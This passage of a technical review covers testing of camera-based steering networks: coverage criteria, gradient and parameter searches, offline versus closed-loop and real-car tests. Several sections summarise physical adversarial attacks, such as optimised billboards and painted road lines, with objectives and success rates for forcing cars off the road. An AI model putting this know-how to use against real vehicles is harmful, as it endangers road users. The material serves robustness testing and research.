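To test this, they made 101 faulty copies of a classifier's training setup with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common programming mistakes. The ordinary images detected 44 of the faults and the altered images 46. The altered set therefore isn't always weaker, but a difference of two faults doesn't show that it is better.

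They argue more broadly that a test set's coverage differs from its ability to find faults. A set of only rare, difficult cases could expose many failures while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. This distinction also weakens the case against coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues and Yan and colleagues mainly measured the share of images that failed, whereas Pei and colleagues had hoped that activating new neurons would lead to *different* faults. A set with fewer failures could still expose more separate weaknesses.

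None of these studies settles whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults in steering networks, because none counts separate faults. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which failures had the same cause. Following DeepCrime's approach, researchers could introduce known faults into the training of a steering network, for example by leaving out all images of dark roads, and compare how many of those faults a coverage-guided search and a random search detect with the same number of test images.

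### Covering the outputs instead

*Fuzzing the brain* (Downing, Peng and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring what a network does rather than which neurons it uses. The paper tested networks that, like steering models, have numerical outputs. They turn a camera image into settings for a visual prosthesis's electrodes in the eye or brain. Doctors and regulators have set limits on the charge and current that such implants may deliver. Any output above a limit is unsafe, so there is no oracle problem.

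Their software alters images with filters much like DeepTest's and keeps an altered image if it raises a coverage score. They compared eleven strategies, including neuron coverage, completely random images, and random alterations with no coverage score. The two strategies that found the most unsafe outputs, and the most varied ones, score the outputs themselves. One gives higher scores to images that push the outputs towards or past the safety limits. The other divides the range of possible outputs into sections and gives higher scores to images that reach new sections.

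A similar score could divide the change in steering angle between the seed image and the altered image into two-degree ranges. The search would keep an altered image if its change fell in a range that no earlier image from that seed had reached. This would require neither access to the network's neurons nor an activation threshold. It would still require a separate check that the image shows a road, because a completely white image can also produce a new change in angle.

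## Worst-case search: pixel gradients and scene parameters

A coverage-guided search keeps the images that make a network do something new, while a worst-case search looks for the change to the image, within stated limits, that moves the steering angle furthest. The limits can apply to the pixels, none of which may change by more than a small amount, or to the scene, where only a few settings such as fog density may vary. A network can do well under one kind of limit and badly under the other.

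### Two ways to set the limits

Let $f(x)$ be the network's angle for the seed image $x$. With a limit on the pixels, the problem is to find

$$\max_{\|\tau\|_\infty\le\epsilon}|f(x+\tau)-f(x)|$$

where $\tau$ holds the change to each pixel value and no change may be larger than $\epsilon$. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, define attacks on driving networks in this form. In one of their examples, a change too faint to see moves a network's angle from 0.1 to 21 degrees.

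With a limit on the scene, the problem becomes

$$\max_{s\in S}|f(T_s(x))-f(x)|$$

Here $T_s$ is the software that alters the image, $s$ is its settings, and $S$ is the range the tester allows. For fog, $s$ could be the density $\beta$ alone.

A tester can also choose a steering error and search for the smallest change that causes it. Machiraju and Balasubramanian generated just enough fog to change a steering network's angle by at least a chosen amount. Fog is easy to see, so they required the original and foggy images to be perceptually similar, which is looser than the usual requirement that they look identical.

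| | Pixel changes, searched by gradient | Scene settings, searched by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The network's weights | Only its outputs |
| Unknowns | 49,152 for a 128 × 128 colour image | From one to a few dozen |
| Cost of each step | One calculation forwards and one backwards through the network | One run of the network on a stored image, or one simulated drive |
| Realism | A camera is unlikely to record the change by chance | As good as the software that draws the effect |
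| If the search finds nothing | It met no failure along the path it took | There was no failure at the settings it tried |

A search over pixels or scene parameters that finds no error does not prove that none exists. Formal verification can prove that no small change to an image causes an error, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *RobOT* that it takes a lot of computation and works only for some network designs. A tester can also try every setting when there are few enough, as with DeepXplore's 510 possible brightness changes.

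The table pairs gradients with pixels and trial runs with scene settings because testers usually combine them that way. But a gradient search can also adjust a scene setting directly if the software can calculate how each pixel depends on that setting. DeepXplore's lighting change is a simple example.

### Ten thousand small changes

One example is a network that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weights alternate between +0.001 and −0.001, and an output of 1 means a steering angle of 25 degrees.

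Brightening every pixel by the same amount adds as much through the positive weights as it subtracts through the negative ones, so the angle doesn't change. If each pixel with a positive weight is instead raised by 0.01 and each pixel with a negative weight is lowered by 0.01, all the changes shift the output in the same direction. The total shift is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1, or 2.5 degrees. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, each pixel changes by about two and a half levels.

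| Change to the image | Largest change to a pixel | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0° |
| Each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random | 0.01 | Typically 0.025° |
| Each pixel 0.01 in the direction of its weight | 0.01 | 2.5° |
| Even fog that halves the contrast, on a seed image with an angle of 5° | Up to 0.5 | 2.5° |

Random noise does little because most of its effects cancel. Even half of the worst case is 50 standard deviations from the average result, too far for any feasible number of random tests to reach. The gap also widens with image size. With four times as many pixels and the same weights, the chosen change moves the angle four times as far, but random noise only twice as far.

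The fog in the last row halves the network's output regardless of the fog's brightness, so the error depends on the bend. This fog causes the same error as the chosen change but may alter pixels fifty times as much. A test that limits changes to 0.01 per pixel excludes this fog, so passing it doesn't show that the network can handle fog.

In a real network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. If $g_p$ is the gradient for pixel value $p$, the largest possible change in the output is roughly

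$$\epsilon\sum_p|g_p|$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which produces the worst case if the network is linear. Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient at each one.

Wang and colleagues use the same sum to judge how close such a search is to finishing. Using the current gradient, they estimate the most that any permitted change could contribute and subtract what the changes made so far contribute. In the example, this gap is 0.1 at the start, 0.05 when every pixel has moved halfway and 0 at the end. In a real network, a gap of 0 means that no small further step would help, though a worse image may still exist elsewhere within the limit.

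### What a clean run of weather tests shows

Suppose a tester draws $n$ weather conditions at random and the network handles all of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

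After 300 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1 per cent. The bound doesn't measure how bad the remaining failures are or how easily a search could find them. The linear network would pass a million random brightness tests and still have the 2.5-degree error.

Even with a single setting, random draws can miss a failure. If a network fails only in a band of fog densities covering 1 per cent of the range, 100 random draws will miss the band 37 per cent of the time. An evenly spaced grid with gaps narrower than the band would always hit it. A search might find it sooner if the error grows as the density approaches the band.

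The bound also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. If the software picks every visibility between 50 and 1,000 metres equally often, the bound applies to that mixture, not to the fog on a particular motorway in November. To get a failure rate for that motorway, the tester has to sample each condition as often as it occurs there.

The draws must also be independent, and frames of a video are not. The Udacity test set has 5,614 frames, and if a network handled all of them in added rain, the 3/$n$ bound on its failure rate would be about 0.05 per cent. But at 20 frames per second, those frames cover less than five minutes of driving. If the road changes enough to count as a new test only every ten seconds, there are 28 tests and the bound is about 10 per cent.

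In the filter benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues, zigzag lines caused no failures in 50 runs in either simulator. If the runs were random draws, this would put the failure rate below about 6 per cent. But the researchers chose the roads and filter strengths, so the bound doesn't strictly apply and the result describes only those 50 cases.

### Gradient attacks on stored images

In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020), Deng, Zheng and colleagues trained three steering networks on Udacity data and attacked each in five ways. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the output by more than 0.3, which is 7.5 degrees on the 25-degree scale and about three times the networks' RMSE on ordinary images. The table gives the success rates when the attacker had the network's weights.

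| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Optimiser, a new change for each image | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Optimiser, one change for all images | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Generative network, a new change for each image | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Generative network, one change for all images | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

Four of the attacks nearly always worked, but the attacks were allowed to change pixels by very different amounts. The gradient-sign attack took five steps with its size parameter at 0.01, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.05. The generative attack could change one by 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Deng and colleagues attribute the gradient-sign attack's low success to its simple method, but its tighter limit is at least as likely a reason, since in a linear network six times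 the limit allows six times the error. The table is therefore good evidence that all three networks are vulnerable, but it can't reliably show which attack is best.

The attacks also depended heavily on having the target network's weights. The three that could run without them, by using a change computed on one of the other networks, succeeded only 4 per cent of the time on average. The one large exception was a change computed on VGG16, which succeeded against DAVE-2 on 30 per cent of images. Deng and colleagues point out that attacks on image classifiers transfer between networks more easily. A tester who can't get a steering network's weights therefore can't count on finding its worst case by attacking a substitute network.

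Of the four defences they tried, defensive distillation is the most instructive for testers. It trains a new network partly on the internal outputs of the old one, which smooths the gradients. On Epoch, it cut the gradient-sign attack's success rate from about 60 per cent to nearly 10, but it did not stop the generative attacks. A tester who had used only the gradient-sign attack would have concluded that the network was fairly robust. Retraining on attacked images also worked best against the gradient-sign attack.

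Another defence, feature squeezing, compares the steering angle for the original image with the angle for a copy that has fewer colours or a slight blur. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it treats the image as an attack. The best threshold caught 78 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary images, which at 20 frames per second is one false alarm every second. The last defence monitored the graphics processor for unusual use, but an attacker who prepared a single change in advance and added it to every frame caused almost none.

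Deng and colleagues assume an attacker who has put malicious software into the car and can alter images between the camera and the steering model. Such an attacker might also be able to send a false steering command. Attacks that change an object beside the road do not need this access.

### A billboard that turns the steering

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, searched for a picture that would mislead a steering network from a roadside billboard. One picture has to work in every frame as the car approaches, so they added up the error over all the frames:

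$$\max_{\Delta}\sum_i L\big(f(x_i+p_i(\Delta)),A_i\big)$$

The picture is $\Delta$, and $p_i$ shrinks and tilts it to fit the billboard in frame $i$. $L$ measures the distance between the network's angle and the reference angle $A_i$. The software computes a gradient for each frame, keeps the pixels with the most influence, and maps their changes back onto the billboard. It normally keeps a new version of the picture only if the total error rises. It also avoids colours that a printer can't reproduce and corrects for how the camera records colour.

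In seven recorded scenes, the average steering error reached 41.93 degrees for the worst combination of scene and network. Zhou and colleagues then printed pictures for a real six-by-four-foot billboard and drove past it at 20 miles an hour, starting about 30 metres away. They tested a version of DAVE-2, using one picture to push it left and another to push it right in each light condition.

| Light | Direction | Expected error | Measured error | Frames above 19.8° |
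|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny | Right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk | Left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | Right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | Right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

All six pictures moved the steering angle in the intended direction, but the printed versions lost between a quarter and two-thirds of the expected effect. The remaining effect is still strong, given that the network should ignore billboards. The experiment measured the change against the network's own steering without the printed pattern, so it doesn't show how far an ordinary advertisement would have moved the angle.

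The threshold of 19.8 degrees is harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues chose it because a car moving 19.8 degrees off course would drift a metre in a third of a second. But a steered car follows a curve, so it would drift less in that time. If 19.8 degrees is the angle of the road wheels, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles would drift about 60 centimetres. If it is the angle of the steering wheel, as the description of the Udacity data in *DeepBillboard* suggests, the drift would be only about 4 centimetres at a steering ratio of 14.4 to 1. A 19.8-degree steering-wheel error would matter if it lasted for the whole 30-metre approach, because the drift would then reach about 4 metres.

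A person drove the car in all of these videos, so the network's errors never changed the camera's view. This matters because, as *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) describes, the further a billboard pushes a car off its path, the less the view resembles the frames its image was designed for, and the weaker the attack becomes.

Their tool rebuilds the picture while the car moves. At each step $n$ of a simulated drive, it looks for the picture $\eta$ that minimises

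$$L_1\big(f(x_n+\eta),\,\text{target}\big)+\sum_{t<n}L_2\big(f(x_t+\eta),\,\psi_t\big)$$

The $L_1$ term pulls the current angle towards the target, such as full left. The sum keeps the angles for earlier frames close to $\psi_t$, the car's actual steering, because otherwise a car shown the final picture would not reach its present position.

von Stein and colleagues tested this in the BeamNG simulator with a DAVE-2 network trained on 82,193 images. They also rebuilt DeepBillboard from its description, since its published code did not run. For each case, they made 50 billboards and drove past each ten times. A success means that the car crashed or left the road. The billboards were grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 coloured cells, and the table shows the coarsest and finest.

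| Road and forced turn | DeepBillboard, 5 × 5 | DeepManeuver, 5 × 5 | DeepBillboard, 15 × 15 | DeepManeuver, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.6% | 26.4% | 0% | 21.0% |
| Straight, right | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 88.6% |
| Right-hand bend, left | 0.2% | 54.6% | 17.6% | 3.4% |
| Right-hand bend, right | 47.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 81.6% |
| Left-hand bend, left | 1.4% | 9.2% | 0% | 0% |
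| Left-hand bend, right | 67.6% | 85.6% | 0% | 6.0% |

DeepManeuver's success rate was 20.7 percentage points higher on average across all three grids, but the direction of the turn often mattered more than the tool. Both tools could force a car off a straight road to the right almost every time, but not reliably to the left. Von Stein and colleagues attribute this to the training track, which had five right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. The billboards may have exposed a gap in the training data that a much simpler test could also have found.

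Finer billboards were usually less effective, even though a finer grid can reproduce any picture a coarser one can if its number of cells is a multiple of the coarser grid's, as 15 is of 5. The search had evidently fitted its pictures too closely to the frames it used, which later drives never repeated exactly. Adding unknowns makes the worst case worse on a fixed image, but it doesn't necessarily do so on the road.

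Adapting the picture also takes longer. When the search began 28 metres from the billboard, DeepManeuver took 405 seconds to make a picture, compared with 53 seconds for DeepBillboard.

*UniAda* reports a comparison with DeepManeuver on 14 recorded urban drives, using a single faint change for each whole video. UniAda caused average steering errors of 29.2, 25.6 and 3.5 degrees on three driving networks, compared with 22.6, 17.0 and 0.6 degrees for DeepManeuver. The third network, MotionTransformer, was much harder to mislead with either tool. These results don't show that UniAda would be better at forcing a car off the road, because DeepManeuver's advantage is that it responds to the car's movement, and a recorded car does not respond to the attack.

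### Black lines on the road

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, searched a much smaller set of changes. They painted one or two black lines on the road in the CARLA simulator and varied only the lines' position, angle and spacing. A driver might mistake such lines for skid marks and ignore them. The attacks mainly targeted the network that comes with CARLA, which learned by imitating human driving.

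Trying every combination of settings on a coarse grid takes 375 drives for one line, which has two settings, and 12,960 for two independent lines, which have four. At 20 to 40 seconds a drive, the two-line search would take three to six days for a single stretch of road on one simulator, although Boloor and colleagues put it at about 45 days.

They used Bayesian optimisation to reduce the number of drives. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model to predict the score for any untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. The next drive uses the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score. Suppose the best score so far is 10. If a line similar to the best one has a predicted score of 10.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its expected improvement is 0.32. If a very different line has a predicted score of 8 with a standard deviation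 of 4, its expected improvement is 0.79, so the search tries the second line next.

Each search had 1,000 drives. The Bayesian search chose its first 400 at random, and up to that point it did about as well as pure random search. It then pulled ahead, and by the end it had found more successful attacks than random or grid search on left bends, right bends and straight roads.

The choice of quantity to maximise made a large difference. If a car swerves 10 degrees left and then 10 degrees right to recover, the sum of its steering angles is zero, but the sum of the absolute differences from the normal drive is 20. On right-hand bends, 95.2 per cent of the 600 drives that the optimiser selected ended in a collision when it used absolute differences, compared with 9.5 per cent when it used the plain sum. On straight roads, the figures were 7.5 per cent and zero. These are not failure rates for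 painted lines in general, because the optimiser selected lines that were predicted to work.

Boloor and colleagues also examined which parts of the image the network responded to. The network seems to have partly mistaken the lines for a kerb or barrier of the kind common on left-hand bends, so it steered left on a right-hand bend. An engineer can act on that explanation, which is rarely true of a pattern of faint pixel changes.

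### Gradients and trial runs on the same problem

Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, made the most direct comparison between the two ways of searching. They attacked CARLA's imitation-learned network with coloured rectangles on the road and let both searches adjust the same settings.

The simulator can't supply gradients, so during the search they replaced it with a simple formula that pastes the rectangles onto recorded frames. The gradient passes from the steering angle through the pixels to each rectangle's colour and shape. To allow for the car correcting itself, they recorded three drives past each spot, one normal, one with random nudges to the left and one with random nudges to the right.

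The gradient search needed 61 simulator runs for each stretch of road and took up to 2.5 hours. Bayesian optimisation needed 1,000 runs and took 7 to 25 hours. The table gives averages over 40 stretches of road, with the final attacks driven in the full simulator. The penalty includes 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

| Rectangles | Settings | Path deviation, Bayesian | Path deviation, gradient | Penalty, Bayesian | Penalty, gradient |
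|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 4.53 | 6.04 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 4.73 | 6.65 |

With four settings, gradient search and Bayesian optimisation caused almost the same deviation. With 35, gradient search did far better, while Bayesian optimisation gained almost nothing from the extra rectangles. A tester who varies only fog density and brightness therefore gains little from gradients and can test a network without seeing its weights. With dozens of settings, gradients justify the work of building a formula like the one Yang and colleagues used.

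Neither experiment includes an attack on unrestricted pixels, and no published study appears to compare pixel gradients, random search and parameter search on one steering network. *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2024) compares several searches that use only a network's outputs, each with up to 2,000 tries, on systems that locate objects around a car. The best of these searches seems to depend on the type of image change. Bayesian optimisation did best for colour shifts, but the framework's own search methods beat it on motion blur and on combined scaling and shifting.

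### Costs on newer driving systems

Many current systems plan a path instead of producing a single steering angle, and computing gradients through them can take a lot of time and memory. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports attacks on planners that use diffusion models. On one graphics processor, changing the pixels took 2 to 5 minutes for each recorded drive, and a patch that had to work for the whole drive took 15 to 20 minutes. For one planner, the gradient calculation did not fit in memory until the researchers cut the number of candidate paths from 100 to 4 and shortened the diffusion process. Because the search attacked this reduced planner, it may have missed worse cases for the full one.

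*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) avoids this overhead by training a simpler substitute for the planner and computing gradients through that. The search adjusts another car's steering and acceleration rather than the image. Producing 50 dangerous scenes took about 30 GPU-hours for the search and 70 for rendering. By the paper's estimate, a search without gradients that ran the real planner on every candidate would take about 4,300 GPU-hours. Repeated gradient searches tended to find the same failure, so the tool sorts attacks by type and searches for each type separately.

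Searches without gradients remain common when there are few settings to vary. Leonhard and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most harmful tests, over four settings: the type of filter, its strength, and the number and sharpness of the road's bends.

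## From wrong angles on single images to cars leaving the road

A search that runs a whole drive for every test takes far longer than one that compares two steering angles on a stored image. The extra time is worthwhile only if the drives reveal failures that the comparisons miss. In a drive, each wrong angle affects the next image, so the network may correct its error or add to it.

### How a steering error becomes a drift

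A car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 metres a second) and pointing 1 degree away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by 8.33 × sin 1° = 0.145 metres each second. It is a metre off course after about seven seconds.

If the front wheels are 1 degree off instead, the car's heading keeps changing and the drift grows faster. For a speed $v$, a time $t$, a wheel error $\delta$ and a distance $L$ between the axles, the sideways drift is roughly

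$$y\approx\frac{v^2t^2\tan\delta}{2L}$$

The table uses 2.7 metres for $L$ and assumes that nothing corrects the error.

| Steady error at 30 km/h | Drift after 1 second | Drift after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Heading off by 1° | 0.15 m | 0.44 m |
| Front wheels off by 0.5° | 0.11 m | 1.0 m |
| Front wheels off by 1° | 0.22 m | 2.0 m |

A much larger error can do almost no harm if it is brief. If the wheels point 10 degrees too far left for one frame and 10 degrees too far right for the next, at 20 frames per second, the car ends up about a centimetre to one side. Over three seconds of video, the offline score (mean squared error) for this pair of errors is 3.3 square degrees, about 13 times worse than the 0.25 for the steady half-degree error that moves the car a metre.

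A network that has learned to recover also limits how far a steady error can push the car off centre. Suppose it steers 1 degree back towards the centre for every metre the car is off. A constant error of half a degree then leaves the car half a metre from the centre, where the error and the correction cancel out. If fog halves the correction, the car settles a metre off. A test on images recorded from the middle of the lane can't detect the weaker correction, because the car in those images never needs to recover.

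### Two studies of the same networks, offline and driving

Haq, Shin, Nejati and Briand measured how often offline and closed-loop tests disagree. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, they let Autumn and Chauffeur steer a car through 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. For the extended study, they added Komanda, the contest's winner, and used 90 scenarios that covered every pair of values for 32 features of the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings.

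For the offline score, they ran the simulator's autopilot through each scenario and compared the network's angles with the autopilot's. They accepted a mean absolute error below 0.1, or 2.5 degrees on the 25-degree scale. For the closed-loop score, they recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, capped it at 1.5 metres and rescaled it from 0 to 1. They accepted values below 0.7, or about a metre.

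| Network | Scenarios | Both acceptable | Only the angles unacceptable | Only the drive unacceptable | Both unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, first study | 50 | 4 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Chauffeur, first study | 50 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 24 |
| Autumn, second study | 90 | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
| Chauffeur, second study | 90 | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Komanda, second study | 90 | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 |

Offline testing missed 39 of the 87 unsafe drives in the first study and 150 of the 224 in the second. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Haq and colleagues attribute such cases to small errors that accumulate.

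By contrast, 74 of the 76 scenarios with large offline errors ended in unsafe drives. In the other two, the car stayed just inside the limit for lane departure, and the researchers think it would have crossed that limit on a longer road. The high proportion partly reflects how common unsafe drives were in the second study, where they made up 83 per cent of the total. At that rate, about 63 of the 76 scenarios would have ended in an unsafe drive even if the offline score had been irrelevant.

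The 2.5-degree threshold is also lenient. Haq and colleagues derived it from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The car travels 22.5 metres in that time, so a one-metre drift corresponds to a *heading* error of 2.5 degrees. If the front wheels were off by 2.5 degrees for that long, the car would drift about four metres. A wheel error of only 0.6 degrees would cause a one-metre drift.

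However, a stricter threshold would not solve the problem. The three networks have average errors of 0.9 to 1.4 degrees on Udacity's ordinary sunny test frames, so all of them would fail a 0.6-degree limit even on unaltered images.

Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which a tester could rely on the offline result and skip the drive. They ran over 700 scenarios in about 350 hours and used software to extract rules from the results. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71 per cent accuracy. The most accurate rule predicted disagreement between Autumn's two results on curved roads, where they differed in about 95 per cent of cases.

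Some of the unsafe drives may be due to the simulated images, since the networks were trained only on real video. The researchers checked this by matching simulated drives to stretches of the Udacity recording with similar steering. The networks' average errors on simulated and real images differed by 0.027 for Autumn, 0.023 for Komanda and 0.080 for Chauffeur. The researchers considered any difference below 0.1 small enough to use simulated images in place of real ones. But Chauffeur's error on real frames is only 0.055, so its difference of 0.080 is larger than the error the simulated images are supposed to reproduce.

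### Scoring the seconds before a failure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the first study and disputed its main conclusion. They objected that the offline score averaged the error over a whole drive, so a long stretch of good steering could hide the bad steering just before the car left the road. They also objected that the reference angles came from an autopilot that stayed in its lane. Once the network's car had drifted, the autopilot's angle was no longer correct for the image from the network's camera.

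The researchers retrained Autumn and Chauffeur for the radio-controlled Donkey Car and for its simulator. In each setting, each network drove 18 laps with image filters that made it leave the track, and they compared these with laps on which the car stayed on the track. For the failed laps, they scored only the last three seconds before the car left the track. They paired each image with the most similar labelled image from the same part of the track and used the labelled image's steering angle as the correct answer.

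On the simulated laps, the old method missed 20 of the 36 failures and the new one missed two. On the physical car, the new method also missed two of 36. (One cell in the printed results suggests four, but the totals and the text are consistent with two.) The new method also raised nine false alarms on the physical car, some because the network took a bend differently from the human driver but stayed on the track.

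The replication therefore shows that the networks' angles usually become visibly wrong before a failure. It doesn't show that a tester could have skipped the drive, because choosing the three seconds requires knowing when the car left the track. Only the failed laps had filters, which also makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

The studies agree that a car can leave the road even when its average error over a whole drive is low, that offline testing raised few or no false alarms in simulation, and that errors on simulated images can be close to those on real ones. They disagree mostly about which images to score. Testers could make offline tests more useful by adding images taken near the edge of the lane, labeled with the steering needed to recover.

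Path-planning networks can have the same problem with offline scores. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a network that predicts the points a car should drive through. A basic version predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the full version on 10,000 recorded examples, but it drove much worse in closed-loop tests.

### From a simulated car to a model car

Closed-loop tests in a simulator, including the 2025 benchmark of 32 filters by Lambertenghi and colleagues, do not show whether the same images would send a physical car off the road. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared simulated and physical driving directly. They built a virtual copy of an 11-metre indoor track and trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for the virtual and physical Donkey Car. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

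In ordinary driving, the distributions of steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed, which a comparison of angles alone would have missed. The physical car took sharper turns and corrected itself more often. Likely causes of the difference are noise in the camera images and the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels.

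The researchers then ran 642 single laps with altered images. Some laps used one of 19 filters at one of five strengths, and others used a fixed adversarial pattern added to every frame.

| Alteration | Laps in each setting | Left the track, simulator | Never got back, simulator | Left the track, model car | Never got back, model car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 285 | 197 | 152 | 206 | 191 |
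| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 32 | 28 | 22 | 22 |

With filters, the simulated and physical cars failed almost the same number of times, but the physical car was much less likely to recover. The difference in failures depended on the kind of filter. Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation caused 27 failures in 45 simulated laps and 38 on the physical car, while weather filters caused 56 in simulation and 53 on the physical car, in 60 laps each.

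The adversarial pattern was less effective on the physical car. Chauffeur failed on eight of its 12 simulated laps and on none of the physical ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier than simulated ones and that the noise disrupts the pattern. Each setting used a separately trained network, though, which may explain part of the difference.

Of 86 tests that the networks passed in the simulator, they failed 25 on the physical car. High uncertainty in the simulator was a useful warning sign of these failures. The researchers measured uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and seeing how much the steering angle varied. If a tester repeated only the tests with above-median uncertainty on the physical car, they would run 42 of the 86 and find 21 of the 25 failures.

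A model car has a real camera and motor, but it weighs little and drives slowly on an indoor mat. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. They warn that a test on a small car doesn't by itself show that the result holds for a full-size one. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both camera realism and safety outcomes. With only one kind, it is difficult to tell whether a simulator flaw changes a test's outcome.

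### Altered images in a full-size car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested the filters on a public street. Their software altered the live camera images in a Volkswagen Passat before a network modelled on DAVE-2 used them to steer the car at 20 km/h. The street has three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The network was trained on 150 drives on the same street.

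The software had 33 milliseconds to alter each frame. Five of the 41 camera filters were too slow, including those for rain and fog, so the experiment can't test the fog results that dominate DeepTest's violations. Fifteen of the other 36 made the car fail at one or more of five strengths. The offline error in the table is the mean squared change in the steering-wheel angle, in square radians, averaged over the five strengths.

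| Filter | Offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.80 | Finished at the highest strength |
| Image reduced to edges | 0.65 | Finished at the highest strength |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too far at the three highest strengths |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Steered too far at the three highest strengths |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided at the highest strength |

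Across all combinations of filter and strength, offline error and failure on the road had a correlation of 0.56, so offline testing helps somewhat in choosing what to try on the road. The researchers also report that none of the five worst combinations offline were among the five worst on the road. That comparison is weak, because they appear to have driven each combination only once. If so, every failed combination has the same failure rate, and the choice of the "worst five" among them is arbitrary.

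The failures clustered at a few places along the street, mostly in its middle section. Different filters often made the car fail at the same bend, so the shape of the road probably contributed to the failures along with the altered images.

The same car also drove in real adverse conditions. The network completed all three runs in normal conditions, one of three on wet ground, and none with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare. It failed with real raindrops even though it had coped with the strongest raindrop filter. The real-weather runs used a longer section of the street and took place on other days, so the comparison isn't exact, but a tester who relied on the filter would have wrongly concluded that raindrops were safe.

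Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a system that detects obstacles with laser scanners and plans a path around them. Its offline results predicted failures on the road even less well, with a correlation of 0.40 between lost detections and failures. When random noise was added around nearby objects, the system still detected 94 per cent of the objects it had detected without it, but the car collided at all three noise strengths. The researchers saw vehicles briefly disappear from the system's detections and reappear, which may be enough to disrupt the planned path.

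### openpilot and other current systems

The network in the Passat is new, but its design dates from 2016. Other systems, such as comma.ai's driver-assistance software openpilot, have changed a lot since then. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) explains that an older version of openpilot first detected the lane, then calculated the steering, then sent the command to the car. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes an attack on that version using a patch on the road surface. The attack had to account for changes in the car's path and viewing angle, the same feedback that weakened fixed billboard attacks.

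*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes comma.ai's newer approach, in which a network again steers directly from images.

| | Udacity contest networks | comma.ai's 2025 network |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | One | Two, with wide and narrow views |
| Output | Steering angle | Turning curvature and acceleration |
| Recorded driving | About 28 minutes | 400,000 one-minute segments for its main world model |
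| Practice in closed loop | None | In a simulator that it steers |

The new network still predicts lane lines, but only for display, so a tester who checked whether fog moved the lines on the screen would be testing something that doesn't steer the car.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to drift. Goff and colleagues let the network drive in video generated by a world model, so its input reflects its own earlier errors. A second model supplies the correct action. It also receives images from a few seconds later in the recorded drive, so it can compute a path from the car's current position back to where the human driver ended up. This serves the same purpose as DAVE-2's shifted training images, but it covers a sequence of errors.

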